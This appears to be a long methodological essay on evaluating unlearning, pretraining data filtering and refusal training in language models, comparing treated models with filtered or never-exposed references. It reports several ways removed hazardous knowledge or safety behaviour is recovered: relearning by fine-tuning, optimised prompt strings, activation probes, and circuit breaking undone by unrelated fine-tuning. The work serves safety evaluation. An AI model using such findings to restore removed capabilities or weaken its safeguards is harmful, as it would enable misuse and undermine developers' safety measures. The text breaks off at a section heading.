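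A simpler experiment helps explain why related text can bring back something it doesn't contain. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then removed the lists. Fine-tuning on text that ended with "Anthony" made the model produce "Mark" again. After the longest fine-tuning, "Mark" returned every time if the pair had originally appeared seven times, 23 percent of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. The removal made both names unlikely but left the association between them.

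Hu and colleagues' results on hazardous knowledge are harder to interpret. Gradient ascent lowered the quality of one model's answers to WMDP questions from 5.92 to 1.27 on a 10-point scale, and fine-tuning on general public information raised it to 6.2. They had filtered direct answers out of that text, but they had no model that had never read the hazardous material to compare with. The relearned model scored slightly higher than the original, so the fine-tuning may have taught it new information as well as restoring what it knew. The difference could also be noise, since there were only 70 questions and another language model graded the answers.

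### Tests that supply the answer

Training text can help a model on a test even when it leaves out the answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors in TOFU. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the unseen questions rose significantly, even though the invented authors are unrelated and knowing about one shouldn't help with another. The questions evidently share patterns that make the right answers easier to guess.

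If Feng and colleagues had run this test on a treated model, the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the never-exposed copy of Phi-1.5 gained nothing, probably because it had to produce a book's exact title. Patterns in the data help more when a model chooses among four options, so an evaluator who uses multiple-choice questions especially needs a never-exposed model.

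Prompts can also supply information. In earlier experiments, researchers had optimised a single string of 100 tokens which, when placed before each WMDP biology question, raised a treated model's accuracy to nearly 55 percent. Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying the correct option for 55 percent of about 1,300 questions takes

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

since it takes two bits to pick one option out of four. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15 bits, so the string could carry about 1,500. In principle, then, it had room for the answers.

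This calculation shows only that the string could have contained the answers. The researchers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so there was no obvious way for the other answers to get into it. A second experiment is better evidence. Feng and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with no knowledge removed, which scored 39.9 percent on the biology questions. They trained a copy heavily on the test questions and used it to optimise a string. With that string in the prompt, the original model scored 53.8 percent. The string may have passed on information from the copy or helped the model use what it already knew. Either way, the score rose by 14 points even though there was no removed knowledge to recover.

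The result of such a test also depends on how the model gives its answers. Under one prompt attack, a treated model scored about 54 percent when it chose a letter but only 26 percent when it wrote out the answer. Relearning also usually took fewer examples when they had the same format as the data used for removal, so a model that seems robust when fine-tuned on articles may be less robust when fine-tuned on questions.

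Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators set and disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add. They acknowledge that nobody can reliably measure this in bits. Running the test on a model that was never exposed to the removed knowledge is more direct, because a rise in that model's score can't come from earlier training on it.

The control is useful even when the retraining uses no real data. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) try to restore a removed class to an image classifier without showing it any pictures. They generate random points in the model's feature space, label those the model is least confident about as the missing class, and retrain only the last layer. They then check whether the model recognises real pictures of that class.

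Several treated models recovered the class this way, but so did models retrained without it, to some extent, just as retrained models did under Gao and colleagues' linear probe. Recovery alone therefore doesn't prove that a treated model had retained the class. To account for this, Dehghani and colleagues subtract the retrained model's recovery score from the treated model's. Only some removal methods left more recoverable structure than retraining did.

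### The share of the gap recovered

Researchers often summarise a relearning test, or another attempt to bring knowledge back, by the share of the lost score that returns:

share recovered = (score after the test − score after removal) / (original score − score after removal)

In one published case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 73.2 percent on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning with RMU and 28.0 percent after. A probe that cancelled one component of the model's activations raised the score to 53.9 percent. It therefore recovered (53.9 − 28.0) / (73.2 − 28.0), or 57 percent, of the lost accuracy.

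The calculation doesn't show that 57 percent of the hazardous knowledge survived, because a model that had never read the hazardous material would probably still get some of the questions right from general biology. RMU may have disrupted that general knowledge too, in which case part of the 26-point rise is harmless biology coming back. Cancelling random components didn't raise the score much, so the rise is not a side effect of tampering with activations in general, but that control can't separate hazardous biology from general biology.

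A never-exposed model would help with this. Its score without the probe would show how much of the original model's 73.2 percent depended on the hazardous material, and any rise under the probe would show what the probe itself contributes. The evaluator would run the whole procedure on it, including any search for the most effective settings. The share of the relevant knowledge that returned would then be

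(treated model's score − never-exposed model's score) / (original model's score − never-exposed model's score)

with all three scores measured under the probe. Nobody has pretrained this Llama model without the hazardous material, so the never-exposed scores below are invented. The table also assumes that the probe leaves the original model at 73.2 percent.

| Never-exposed model under the probe | Share recovered beyond that model |
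|---|---|
| 28.0% | 57% |
| 45.0% | 32% |
| 53.9% | 0% |

The familiar figure of 57 percent is correct only if the never-exposed model scores no higher than the RMU model did before the probe. If the never-exposed model scores 53.9 percent, the probe may have restored only general biology knowledge.

Reading the model's written reasoning is a useful further check. In a small sample of questions that the RMU model got right only under the probe, its reasoning supported the correct option 40 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for questions it had answered correctly all along. Some of the apparent recovery was probably luck or a preference for certain answer letters, but the model's reasoning was often poor even on questions it had always answered correctly.

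Comparing only with the original model can also make successful deletion look like failure. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls forgetting "reversible" if brief fine-tuning brings the model almost back to its original score. In one experiment, a removal method lowered a model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 71.0 percent, and one round of fine-tuning on the whole forget set raised it to about 77. A model retrained without that data might also reach 77 percent after the same fine-tuning. Its forgetting would then count as reversible, even though it had no knowledge of the data to recover. The definition is still useful for judging misuse, since someone who wants a dangerous ability cares whether fine-tuning provides it, not whether the model had it before.

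A high share can also come from repairing a damaged model. Another removal method reduced the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 26.4 percent on the biology questions, and unrelated fine-tuning raised it to 54.1 percent, recovering 59 percent of the gap. But the fine-tuning also raised its score on MMLU, the general test, from 24.9 to 54.7 percent. The removal method had left the model guessing at everything, and the fine-tuning had largely restored its ability to answer questions at all.

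Severe damage can produce the opposite error. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, relearning restored about 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous topics to an RMU model, but very little to models whose general behaviour had collapsed. Judged by recovery alone, the collapsed models would look the most secure, so evaluators should also report general ability before and after the test.

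The share recovered also depends on how far the score fell. Suppose one method leaves the Llama model at 26 percent and another leaves it at 40, and relearning brings both to 55. The first model has recovered 61 percent of its gap and the second 45 percent, although both answer the same number of questions correctly. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving each method's model at several stages of removal and comparing those that start relearning with nearly the same accuracy on the forget set.

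## Judge capability removal against filtered and unfiltered models

Researchers who lack a model trained without the dangerous material often aim for a fixed score instead. On WMDP-Bio, the biology part of *The WMDP Benchmark*, that score is usually 25 percent, the result expected from random guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46 percent. RMU cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 73 to 28 percent, which is lower than a person who knows no biology could score with this strategy.

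### Correcting the test

To find out how many questions had this weakness, O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored 55, 51 and 50 percent. All three chose the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed independently, this would have happened about 20 times. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, at least for Llama 3.3, whose reported training data ends three months before WMDP came out.

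O'Brien and colleagues then made two corrected versions of the test:

- The robust version leaves out those 405 questions and keeps the other 868.
- The cloze version shows the model each question without the options. The evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions, because some don't make sense without the options, such as those with the answer "all of the above".

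Guessing still scores 25 percent on both versions, but the realistic floor on the robust version is a little higher. The published scores imply that the three models got between 27 and 34 percent of the remaining 868 questions right from the options alone.

The 405 discarded questions also test some real knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on data without dual-use biology, and it scored 49 percent on these questions, while a model trained on unfiltered data scored 73 percent. On the other 868 questions, the scores were 35 and 43 percent. Both models could have used the length of the answers, so length can't explain why the gap was larger on the discarded questions. Some of the discarded questions have only one option that is a true statement, and a model that knows the subject can pick it without seeing the question. The robust version therefore probably understates how much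 knowledge the filter removed, so an evaluator should also report the score on the full test, which was 40 percent for the filtered model and 53 percent for the unfiltered one.

For a model trained on little text about the topic, this 40 percent is a better estimate of its WMDP-Bio score than 25 percent. It comes from a fairly weak model, so a stronger one with the same gap in its training data would probably score higher.

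### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

The models each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on the same amount of text. According to *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's documentation for the released models, all other training settings were also identical. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage.

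O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they applied to the finished unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains small sets of added weights so that the model's activations on hazardous text point in a direction unrelated to their original one, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. They also tried adding latent adversarial training, which searches for changes to the activations that bring back the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to withstand them.

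For circuit breaking, the unfiltered model is the original model. The filtered model approximates a retrained model for concept removal, with the filter deciding which documents belong to the concept. EleutherAI published these scores:

| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% |
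| Strong filter, then circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% |
| Strong filter, then circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.8% | 24.0% |

With multiple-choice questions and a target of 25 percent, filtering looks like the weakest treatment. It closes 42 percent of the gap between the unfiltered model and guessing, while plain circuit breaking closes 75 percent. With cloze questions, filtering closes the whole gap and plain circuit breaking closes 64 percent. This change in ranking is not noise, but the differences between models that score 24 to 26 percent probably are, because each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

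Comparing against the filtered model also changes the verdict on circuit breaking. The circuit-broken model scores 6 points lower than the filtered model on multiple-choice questions and 5 points higher on cloze questions. A model that had never read the material would be unlikely to score lower on one format and higher on the other. Adding latent adversarial training makes the cloze score match the filtered model's exactly, but leaves the multiple-choice score 8 points lower.

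The last two rows of the table help explain the low multiple-choice scores. Judging by its cloze score, the filtered model had almost no hazardous knowledge left, but circuit breaking still lowered its multiple-choice score by 10 points, compared with 13 for the unfiltered model. Much of what circuit breaking removes on this test may therefore be general biology or skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Latent adversarial training lowered the filtered model's score by 8 points and the unfiltered model's by 16. Circuit breaking also lowered the filtered model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 55.9 to 48.0 percent.

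### How much of the score is exam technique

A filter that removes biology papers could also remove biology exams, and the filtered model might do badly because it had less practice with exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered model and a more lightly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both models gained 2 points on the robust questions. The gap between them stayed at just under 10 points, so lack of practice evidently didn't cause it.

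Exam technique does matter when the two models come from different stages of training. In the final stage of pretraining, the models trained on 50 billion tokens that included many instructions and academic papers. This raised the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score from 38.3 to 43.0 percent, but its cloze score only from 36.1 to 36.3. If an evaluator had compared the finished filtered model with the unfiltered checkpoint from before this stage, the multiple-choice gap would have been 2.9 points instead of 7.6.

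In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen a filtered model by training it on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false. This often raised its scores on hazardous biology. The model shouldn't learn correct facts from false papers, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped it use patterns in the test.

### Which filtered model to use

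A filtered model's scores depend on the filter. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much narrower filter, which ran a classifier on the documents flagged by the word list and dropped only those rated more likely than not to be hazardous. This filter removed 0.9 percent of the documents in the main stage and 2.0 percent in the final stage. The model scored 38.0 percent on multiple choice and 29.4 percent on cloze questions.

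Plain circuit breaking scores 29.1 percent on cloze questions, which matches this model but is 5 points above the strongly filtered one. Whether circuit breaking removed enough depends on which of the two models better represents what the developer promised to remove. The strong filter dropped about nine times as many documents in the main stage, and many of them must have been ordinary biology. On a labelled test set that included web documents, it caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous by the researchers' definition.

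A broad filter suits a developer who cares most about missing nothing. But it makes a harsh reference for a treatment meant to leave ordinary biology alone, because the treated model will seem to have kept too much. Training with several filters, as O'Brien and colleagues did, at least shows how much the reference score depends on the filter, and it gives a rough idea of the noise. One model with a weaker filter in the final stage scored 34.0 percent on multiple choice, slightly below the 35.4 percent scored by the model with the strong filter throughout.

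### The ranking after fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of material the filter had removed. They made two passes over 24,453 papers that WMDP's creators had collected as sources for its questions, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. After only a little of this training, the circuit-broken model was back at the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models improved too, but were still below that level at the end.

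The filtered model is the control in this relearning test. The circuit-broken model improved much faster, so it must have kept a good deal of what it learned in pretraining.

Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, also undid circuit breaking, even though it wasn't aimed at biology, and it had no effect on the filtered models' scores. An evaluator who had stopped at the multiple-choice scores would have recommended circuit breaking to a developer planning to release the weights. Any customer who then fine-tuned the model for an unrelated purpose could have undone the circuit breaking by accident.

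Filtering is less effective when the user supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one, while the circuit-broken models still tended to fail. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every model they tested answered well. A developer can therefore use the filtered model to support the claim that a model lacks knowledge of the material, but not the claim that it can't help someone who has the papers.

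O'Brien and colleagues call a model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after an attack. This is a sensible standard for misuse, but meeting it shows resistance only to the attacks someone has tried. An attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more, and 305 million tokens is less than 0.06 percent of what the models had already trained on. The researchers expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

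The unfiltered model also scores fairly low. It gets 53 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a released chat model of similar size, gets 72 percent. A filtered model that stays below 53 percent isn't necessarily safe. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models shows what the filter achieved at one scale, but a decision about release needs a limit based on what an attacker could do with the model.

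### Expressing the difference as lost compute

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, with and without medicine, which they chose as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They measured the effect of filtering by calculating, in four steps, how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one.

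1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and measure each one's loss on medical articles. The loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens in the text, so a higher number means worse predictions.
2. Plot loss against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to a power law, L = A × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C the compute, and A and α are constants.
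3. Measure the filtered model's loss, and read off the compute at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss.
4. Divide the filtered model's compute by that number to get the compute slowdown.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold when Rathi and Radford dropped whole medical documents and more than 7,000-fold when they replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder. On medical text, the token-filtered model was about as good as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

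These numbers depend heavily on how quickly unfiltered models improve. If the power law holds, then

slowdown = (loss of filtered model / loss of unfiltered model with the same compute)^(1/α)

The exponents in the next table are only illustrations. The loss ratios would give slowdowns of 30 and 7,000 if α were 0.05.

| Filtered loss ÷ unfiltered loss | Slowdown if α = 0.05 | Slowdown if α = 0.10 |
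|---|---|---|
| 1.185 | 30 | 5.5 |
| 1.557 | 7,000 | 84 |

In the bottom row, the filtered model's loss is 56 percent higher than the unfiltered model's in both columns. If loss falls slowly with compute, an unfiltered model can reach that higher loss with a tiny fraction of the compute, so the slowdown is very large. If loss falls twice as fast, the slowdown is the square root of what it was. Two papers can report very different slowdowns for equally effective filters if their unfiltered models improve with compute at different rates. Evaluators should publish the losses and the unfiltered curve along with the slowdown.

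The figure of 7,000 also seems to lie beyond the range that Rathi and Radford measured. They trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. Their largest unfiltered model had about 30 times as many parameters as their smallest and used about 890 times as much compute. A model with one seven-thousandth of the largest one's compute would have about 22 million parameters, roughly a third as many as the smallest they trained, so they would have had to extrapolate to get its loss. The slowdown of 30 for document filtering is more reliable because it is well within the measured range.

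A reported slowdown should also include the model size. Rathi and Radford found that loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute for filtered models than for unfiltered ones. If the filtered and unfiltered exponents are α_f and α_u, the slowdown grows with compute C in proportion to C^(1 − α_f/α_u). If α_f is half of α_u, 100 times as much compute makes the slowdown 10 times larger with the same filter. This is good news for developers of large models if the trend continues, but Rathi and Radford warn that it might reverse, since very capable models may be able to learn from the few examples a filter misses.

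### Loss on medical text and ability in medicine

Predicting medical text is different from being able to use it. Token filtering gives the model no training in producing the filtered medical words, so it assigns them a low probability when they appear in a test article. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that measuring loss favours this kind of filtering. They also removed non-medical tokens from the test articles, which probably makes the difference in loss look larger than it would on complete articles.

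They therefore trained their largest models to answer questions. The models trained on filtered data scored close to guessing on two medical exams but showed no clear decline in other sciences or the humanities. The token-filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and answered ordinary health questions correctly far less often. One of these models attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. This supports the conclusion that token filtering removes much more medical ability than document filtering does, although a ratio of 7,000 to 30 would be a poor guide to how much more.

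The filter has to run from the start of training to produce a good reference. In models with up to 521 million parameters, starting token filtering 40 percent of the way through training made the slowdown about ten times smaller. Rathi and Radford also deliberately flipped some labels, and found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A treated model that falls short of a perfectly filtered model might therefore match a model trained with a more realistic filter.

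A 7,000-fold slowdown also doesn't measure how much training an attacker would need to teach a filtered model medicine. The model has already learned grammar, reasoning and a good deal of biology, and fine-tuning can build on all of it. An evaluator has to run that fine-tuning to find out how quickly the model could learn medicine.

### A model that resists relearning better than a filtered one

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran this test on models trained with filtering alone and on models that also received further treatment. The models had 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, and medicine was again the unwanted subject. The document filter removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Their own method trained the model on the remaining text, but after every 50 ordinary steps it added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents the filter had removed, which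 increased compute by about 2 percent.

They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, and counted how many tokens the model needed to predict held-out PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model did before fine-tuning. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached that level fastest. The table gives the averages over three fine-tuning runs, in millions of tokens.

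| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during pretraining increased the number of tokens needed for relearning twentyfold compared with filtering alone. A model can therefore resist relearning better than a filtered model does. Lee and colleagues put the filtered model at 100 percent on their robustness scale, which is reasonable if the aim is to imitate a model that never had the ability. On a similar scale, Glarou and Jaggi's model could score well above 100 percent.

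The suppressed model doesn't necessarily know less medicine than the filtered one. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, while the suppressed model's was 8.04 higher. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the suppressed model gave a typical PubMed token about 1/3,000 of the probability that the unfiltered model did. Ignorance of medicine alone doesn't lower the probability that much. Judged as concept removal, with the filtered model as the target, this is severe over-removal. A developer who wants to make misuse harder may not mind, provided the damage stays within medicine. In the largest model it mostly did, and the loss on biology questions was only slightly higher than after filtering alone.

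A high loss before fine-tuning doesn't by itself make a model hard to retrain. Optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights, keep a running record of recent gradients. Glarou and Jaggi compared two setups, one in which pretraining and suppression shared a record and one in which each had its own. In the smallest model, the shared record left the PubMed loss 11.0 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.5 for separate records. Yet the two models needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as the filtered model. An evaluator who looked only at the loss before fine-tuning would have thought the shared record was far more effective.

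The timing of the suppression matters more. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents after pretraining, their 521-million-parameter model needed only 1.06 times as many tokens as the filtered one. Suppression throughout pretraining raised this to 13.5 times. They pretrained each model only once, so the exact ratios could change with a different seed.

### Why 0.1 million tokens and 300 million can both be right

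O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models stayed below the unfiltered model after about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens, or about 16 papers of the average length in O'Brien and colleagues' data. The 2.09 million tokens for the suppressed model equal only about 340 such papers.

The two experiments used different models and subjects, and they also measured "catching up" differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict the text of scientific papers. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages. A model can get better at predicting papers by learning how they are written, without learning much medicine.

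Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation. They also measured the models' loss on the correct answers to medical questions, before fine-tuning and once the PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's. These are the results for the models with 521 million parameters, given as the difference in loss above the unfiltered model.

| Treatment | Loss on medical answers before fine-tuning | Loss when PubMed loss matches |
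|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | +5.33 | +2.32 |

When the filtered model caught up on PubMed, it was no better at answering medical questions than before, so the 0.12 million tokens it needed at this size do not measure how much fine-tuning it takes to teach it medicine. The RMU model improved greatly on medical questions, but only to about the level of the filtered model it had started from, so fine-tuning had removed nearly everything that RMU added. The suppressed model was still worse than the filtered one at this point, even after about 13 times as much fine-tuning, which is better evidence of lasting resistance than the number of tokens alone.

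The unfiltered model needs the same fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi compared each treated model after fine-tuning with an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned. If they had fine-tuned the unfiltered model as well, its PubMed loss would presumably have fallen quickly as it learned the style of the papers, and the filtered model would have taken longer to catch up. An evaluator can plot both models' losses after the same number of fine-tuning tokens. The remaining gap is a better measure of missing medical knowledge, because both models have had the same chance to learn the style.

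### RMU instead of filtering, or on top of it

Rathi and Radford also tested RMU, and their result seems to contradict Glarou and Jaggi's. Rathi and Radford's largest models needed 1.5 times fewer tokens to reach the unfiltered model's loss with RMU than with document filtering, which suggests that RMU is less durable than filtering. Glarou and Jaggi's models needed about 1.5 times more tokens with RMU, which suggests that it is more durable.

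| | Rathi and Radford | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Model before RMU | Not stated, but probably unfiltered | Filtered |
| Largest model | 1.8 billion parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
| Optimiser in pretraining | AdamW | Mostly Muon |
| Medical text used for RMU | PubMed papers | Web documents |
| Text used to preserve other abilities | Books from Project Gutenberg | Filtered web text |
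| RMU settings | The same for every model size | Chosen separately for each size |
| Tokens needed, relative to document filtering | 0.67 | 1.47 |

The most important difference is the model that RMU started from. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to an already filtered model, so their ratio measures what RMU adds to filtering. Rathi and Radford don't explicitly say which model they used, in either the main text or the description of their RMU settings. But they present RMU as an alternative to filtering, and the natural way to test that is to apply it to an unfiltered model. If they did, their ratio compares RMU alone with filtering alone.

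On this reading, the two results fit together quite well. If the fine-tuning needed after document filtering is 1 unit, an unfiltered model needs 0, since it is already at the target, and RMU alone needs 0.67. If the effects of RMU and filtering added up, the combination would need 1.67. Glarou and Jaggi measured 1.47. The agreement could be a coincidence, given how much else differs between the experiments, but the results clearly don't require either paper to be wrong.

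The RMU settings could also account for part of the difference. A coefficient sets the length of the random vector that RMU uses. Glarou and Jaggi point out that typical activation sizes differ between models, so the same coefficient can have a strong effect in one model and a weak one in another. They scaled it to each model, tried many combinations of settings, and, among those that didn't damage other abilities too much, kept the one that was hardest to undo. Rathi and Radford used one coefficient throughout. They found that RMU lost durability faster than filtering as models grew, and the fixed coefficient may have caused some of that decline. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, RMU on top of filtering needed between 1.34 and 1.47 times as many tokens as filtering alone at every model size, with no sign of a decline as models grew.

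A ratio of 1.47 is also less precise than it looks. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model caught up after about two and a half steps and the RMU model after fewer than four. A difference of about one step could easily depend on the learning rate or the order of the papers. The suppressed model took about 51 steps, so its advantage doesn't depend on these details.

The two papers' results on token filtering also differ. Rathi and Radford's numbers imply that a model with token filtering needed nearly nine times as much fine-tuning as one with document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of only 2.2 in their largest models. Model size might explain the difference, since the advantage of token filtering grew with size in both papers. The amount of text removed could also matter. Glarou and Jaggi set their document filter to catch 99 percent of medical documents,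 which meant removing many harmless ones too, and a stricter document filter leaves less for token filtering to improve on. The starting point for RMU can't explain the difference, because this comparison doesn't involve RMU.

An evaluator could settle the question about RMU by comparing an unfiltered model, a filtered model of the same size, and a copy of each treated with RMU. O'Brien and colleagues have already released such a set for circuit breaking. On cloze questions, circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's score by 7 points but didn't lower the filtered model's. Even a correct measurement of what a treatment removes therefore applies only to the kind of model that was treated.

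## Judge refusal training against models that never had it

Developers use refusal training to change which requests a model answers while leaving its knowledge unchanged. The ideal reference for measuring its effect is a model that has the same knowledge and follows instructions equally well but never learned to refuse. Hardly anyone outside the companies that build the models has such a model, and the usual substitutes all differ from the trained model in other ways.

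| Reference | What differs besides refusal training |
|---|---|
| Base model | Instruction-following, chat format and tone; it may also refuse some requests already |
| Instruction-tuned model without safety data | Less training overall, unless other data replaced the safety examples; some refusals may remain in the ordinary instruction data |
| Helpful-only model from the same base | Often the stage of training; it may also have had some refusal training |
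| Previous release | Architecture, data and general ability; it also had refusal training of its own |

An evaluator can't tell from the label "instruction-tuned" whether a released model has learned to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with about 70 percent of harmful requests. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 99 percent of harmful prompts after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. The two tests used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A researcher who needs a reference model without refusal training should therefore train one from the same base model and instruction data as the refusal-trained model, with the safety examples taken out.

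Even then, the model may decline some questions because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes these refusals from refusals of harmful requests. Ordinary instruction-tuned models learn both, often from different data at different stages. The evaluator should count them separately to avoid crediting safety training with refusals that came from training the model to admit ignorance.

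The previous release is the easiest reference to find, but it can't show how much the refusal training contributed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71 percent of 112 harmful computer tasks, the same as its predecessor, Mythos 5. That comparison helps a customer decide whether to upgrade. But both models had refusal training, so their scores could match whether that training caused almost all of the refusals or almost none.

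Evaluators may also need to rerun the old model if the test has changed. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a virology test that includes images when Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Anthropic then updated the test. On the new version, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 in September, and Mythos 5 scores 0.59. Comparing Mythos 5.1 with the June score would have shown a small gain instead of a small drop, though Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

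Comparing released models doesn't always mislead. Yuan and colleagues saw broadly similar patterns when they compared o3 with GPT-5 and when they compared their matched pair, but they could confirm the similarity only because they had trained the pair.

### Base models that already refuse

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90 percent. Both groups refused 3 percent of harmless requests.

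Later measurements gave lower rates for other base models, and one of them changed completely with the prompt.

| Base model | Prompt | Harmful requests refused by the base model | Refused by the chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B | Chat format, adapted to each model | 48% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain labels for user and assistant | 21% | 98% |
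| Pythia 12B | Plain labels for user and assistant | 13% | Not measured |
| Pythia 12B | The same labels after a description of a helpful, polite assistant | 100% | Not measured |

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* reports the Llama 3.1 figures. The Pythia figures come from a comment on *Base LLMs Refuse Too* by one of its researchers. If a chat model built on Pythia refused 90 percent of the same requests, its training would have added 77 percentage points of refusals relative to Pythia with the plain prompt, but removed 10 relative to Pythia with the longer prompt.

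A base model continues the kind of document the prompt resembles, and in a conversation with a polite assistant, a refusal is a likely reply to a harmful request. ChatGPT answers copied into the training data can't explain all of these refusals, because the data for LLaMA 1 and Pythia predates ChatGPT. Such answers may have contributed to the refusals in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining data is less well documented.

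Some of these answers only look like refusals. Kissane and colleagues found that LLaMA 1 and Pythia sometimes responded that they didn't understand the request or couldn't do it. Pythia often produced nonsense with the plain prompt. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* counts any answer that starts with "I don't" as a refusal, which would include "I don't understand". An evaluator who uses a base model should try at least two prompts and sort a sample of the answers by hand into refusals, useful answers and nonsense.

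Researchers also disagree about whether chat training strengthens an existing tendency to refuse or creates a new one. They can estimate a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse more. Kissane and colleagues found that directions taken from chat models also worked in their base versions, and concluded that chat training in Qwen and Gemma mostly reinforces an existing tendency.

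*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* describes the reverse test. Adding the chat model's own direction made Gemma 2 9B refuse 75 percent of harmless requests, but adding the base model's made it refuse only 9 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 100 and 8 percent. The two sets of results are compatible if chat training builds on the base model's mechanism but also changes it considerably. The exception is the fine-tuned Llama model, which refused 85 percent of harmless requests with the base model's direction added.

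Some developers now begin safety training during pretraining, so their base models have already had part of the intervention. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a standard base model completed 44 percent of unsafe prompts harmfully, compared with 11 percent for a model whose pretraining included safety measures. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a fall from 9.89 to 1.01 percent, also before any fine-tuning. Comparing one of these developers' chat models with its own base model would leave out the safety gained during pretraining. The right reference is a chat model whose pretraining had no safety measures.

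### The same refusal training after filtering

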